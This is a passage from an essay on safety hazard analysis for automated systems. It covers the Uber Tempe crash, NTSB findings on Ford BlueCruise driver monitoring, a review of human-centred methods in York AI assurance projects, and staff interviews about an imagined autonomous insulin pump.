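| Operator looked at her phone | Operator does not brake when a pedestrian is in the car's path | Omission, if "operator watches the road" is a node |
| Car paused before responding | Driving system brakes too late or not at all | Perhaps nothing, because the pause was part of the design |
| Alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact | Operator's feedback arrives too late | Late, if the team considers when the operator needs the alert |
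| Supervisors rarely watched the video | Supervisors lack feedback about operators | Omission, if "video reaches supervisor" is a node |
| Arizona required no safety application for tests | State lacks feedback about the company's safeguards | Probably outside the design under study |

The pause exposes the limit of HAZOP that Heikkilä and colleagues found at the container port, because the car did what its designers intended.

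A FRAM analyst might have found a different problem by talking to the operators. They told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. The company trained them for this, but the software's designers had not built it to account for such pedestrians.

But any method looks good in hindsight, because the five rows are easy to fill in once investigators have established what went wrong. Before the crash, these rows would have been among many others. Phillips and colleagues, for example, wrote more than 400 scenarios for some road signs at a port. An analyst would also have had to discover that supervisors rarely watched the video, and then persuade managers that this mattered more than running extra cars. The NTSB found Uber's risk assessment inadequate, so we cannot tell from the crash whether a competent STPA or HAZOP would have prevented it.

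An assurance case that recorded "two people are in the car" as an assumption might have helped Uber, because removing the second employee would have given someone a reason to re-examine the safety argument.

After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, kept Volvo's safety systems switched on and removed the pause. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.

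### Hands-free driving on the motorway

Even when a camera monitors a driver's attention in real time, its checks can be easy to pass. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes that killed three people in early 2024. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed on certain motorways while the driver watches the road. One car hit a stationary vehicle in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph. The other hit two stationary vehicles in Philadelphia at 72 mph, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Investigators found no record that either driver or either car braked or steered before impact.

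Above 65 mph, the cars' cruise control did not slow down for stationary vehicles. Ford explained that sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped vehicle at long range, and that braking without cause could endanger the traffic behind. Ford also told the NTSB that it would not expect current automatic emergency braking to reach the detection confidence needed to brake in conditions like these. Yet drivers could use hands-free mode at up to 80 mph. The owner's manual included an instruction to keep their eyes on the road but did not mention the 65 mph threshold.

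These explanations describe design choices but not the hazard analysis behind them, so they do not establish what Ford's analysts assumed about drivers. But the design left the driver as the main safeguard against hitting a stationary vehicle at high speed, which works only if the driver is watching. Uber's engineers had also limited automatic braking because of false alarms and relied on a person to make up for that limit.

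An STPA team could have asked how a driver would learn about the threshold. A driver whose car has often slowed from 50 mph for stopped traffic may reasonably believe it will do the same from 75 mph. The investigators did not establish that either driver believed this, but the possibility is a good reason to include the threshold in a loss scenario.

The camera on the steering column counted drivers as distracted only after they had looked away continuously for more than five seconds. A brief glance at the road reset the timer. If half a second is enough to reset it, a driver who repeatedly looks away for 4.5 seconds and back for half a second spends 90% of the time looking away and never gets an alert. The San Antonio driver, who was probably distracted by the navigation screen, repeatedly glanced away from the road with only minimal glances back.

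The camera also could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. The system measured where the driver's eyes pointed and treated this as attention, a mistake that one of Harrington's archetypes covers.

The NTSB recommended that Ford's driver monitoring detect short distractions that add up over time and recognise when a driver is looking at a phone. It also called for stronger federal guidelines and performance standards for partial automation. The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence about the camera because the driver was also speeding and impaired by alcohol.

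### Why these crashes do not give a rate

Investigators rarely write a report when a driver supervising automation looks up in time to avoid a crash. Accident reports therefore show that a failure can happen and how it happens, but not how often people supervising automation fail.

Uber's test cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times. If every trip covered the full 11.2 miles, the cars drove 560,000 miles with one death. The 95% confidence interval for the death rate runs from about one per 22 million miles to one per 100,000 miles, which is too wide to be useful. The estimate is also biased upwards, because nobody would have chosen this route for the calculation if Herzberg had not died there.

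Counting more crashes would help only if companies reported them consistently. The NTSB found that Ford's data-collection programmes did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment, and that manufacturers differed in how many incidents they reported and where they got their information. To find out whether hazard analysis reduces crashes, researchers would also have to compare reliable crash rates from companies that used a method with those from similar companies that did not, over enough miles on similar roads.

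### What project teams do

*Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 projects that a York research programme had supported in fields including healthcare, shipping and farming. It concluded that only one, ASSIST, had applied a method to understand the wider work system around the technology.

ASSIST examined how the Welsh Ambulance Service might use an AI platform made by the company Corti and previously piloted in Copenhagen. The team used SEIPS, the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety, a model of how people, equipment and surroundings combine to produce good or bad care. SEIPS has six elements, which a hospital might apply to the sepsis alert as follows.

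| Element | Question about the sepsis alert |
|---|---|
| Persons | Do temporary nurses know what the score means? |
| Tasks | What does a nurse put off in order to answer an alert? |
| Tools and technology | How many other alarms compete with this one? |
| Organisation | Who tells the ward that the developers have retrained the model? |
| Physical environment | Can a nurse see the screen from the bedside? |
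| External environment | Do national targets discourage doctors from prescribing antibiotics? |

Analysts then consider how the elements affect each other. A screen at the desk may be a minor inconvenience on a well-staffed ward, but on a busy night it may lead a nurse to enter eight patients' measurements together.

The ASSIST team used observations and interviews to recommend how the ambulance service should use the AI, and to draw a "people map" of the users and others with a stake in the system. Preston and colleagues do not report whether the service followed the recommendations or whether care became safer. SEIPS also has no equivalent of guide words or unsafe control actions. It can help a team learn about the temporary nurses and the position of the screen, but the team still has to work out how these could lead to harm.

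The count of one in 22 is too low if it means that only one team used a method that can represent people and their work. Preston and colleagues report that a project on automated vehicles used STPA and FRAM, and that projects on quarrying and factory robots used STPA. Their 22 projects also include SAM, which applied FRAM and SHERPA in intensive care. At least five teams therefore used such a method. But a team can use STPA and still write very little about people, so five may overstate how many teams studied the work closely.

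The reviewers also found that teams used the term "human-centred" loosely. One team developed a neural network that predicts how drivers take back control of a car, and called its framework human-centred. The team involved users in the evaluation, but Preston and colleagues argue that this is not enough without attention to the wider system. They found a similar gap in the AI Clinician project, where they say the team could have considered the work system at several stages of AMLAS. Consulting users and other stakeholders was one of the most common human-centred practices. This is useful, but asking nurses what they want from an alert may not reveal that they enter measurements late.

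This evidence concerns how often teams use the methods, not what the methods would have found. For example, Preston and colleagues suggest that a project on fruit-picking robots may have missed hazards because it was unclear whether the team had considered the full system, but nobody repeated the analysis with STPA to check. The reviewers work at York and are developing their own human-centred assurance framework, so they have some reason to see a need for one. The projects were research demonstrations within a programme about safety. Companies with tighter deadlines may do less safety analysis, although those preparing a product for regulators may do more.

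### What people wanted from an infusion pump

Interviews can supply details of the work that a project team would otherwise have to guess. *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews held in 2019 with four patients, 13 hospital staff, five technology developers and four regulators. The interviews discussed an imagined intensive care pump that would continuously measure a patient's blood sugar and adjust the insulin dose by itself within set limits.

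Staff wanted feedback about what the pump was doing and reassurance that it checked the same things they would. They also wanted alerts, but intensive-care staff may already hear more than 1,000 alarms in a shift. One participant described a patient whose blood sugar stays high although the pump has reached the top of the planned insulin range. This raises the question of whether the pump should keep increasing the dose or call someone. An analyst could turn this question into an unsafe control action in which the pump keeps raising the dose without alerting the nurse when the patient is not responding.

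A nurse disputed that automating the pump would save much time, because nurses adjust a pump while they assess the patient and automation might free up only seconds. In FRAM's terms, the function "adjust the pump" has two outputs, the new dose and a nurse who has just looked at the patient. Designers who automate the adjustment could unknowingly remove this check.

Staff wanted training to maintain their core clinical skills, because they had seen colleagues lose skills after earlier systems arrived. They also wanted to learn how the AI works and where it fails. One developer compared the nurse's new role to monitoring a nuclear power plant from a control room. That role requires practice at spotting faults as well as instruction in how to operate the system.

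Staff saw manual override as a way to stay in control. A nurse who takes over from the pump needs to know both how to switch it off and what doses it has recently given. For example, if the pump has raised the dose three times in the past hour, the nurse must know this before choosing the next dose. The handover screen should therefore show recent doses and blood sugar readings, and the hospital should test whether nurses can use this information under pressure.

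Developers said that manufacturers get feedback from hospitals only sporadically, often after something has gone wrong. They wanted data from systems in use so they could improve them, but did not know who would own or pay for the data. Without an agreement on this, the developers of a sepsis model might never learn that staff had changed how they respond to it.

Staff worried most directly about accountability. Some participants expected the pump's logs to make incidents easier to investigate, but others feared that clinicians would be blamed by default. One nurse imagined a patient dying because a drug had stopped flowing and asked, "Is it good enough to say well the pump didn't tell me?" Sujan and colleagues note a related dispute about Tempe, in which critics object that blaming over-reliance shifts attention from the organisation to the individual.

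The interviews took place in Britain before the pandemic. Nobody had used the imagined pump, so the interviews show concerns and expectations, not how staff would behave. A hospital can still answer the nurse's question before an accident. If it expects nurses to notice a failure that the pump does not report, it must give them a way to detect the failure without relying on the pump, and enough time to check.
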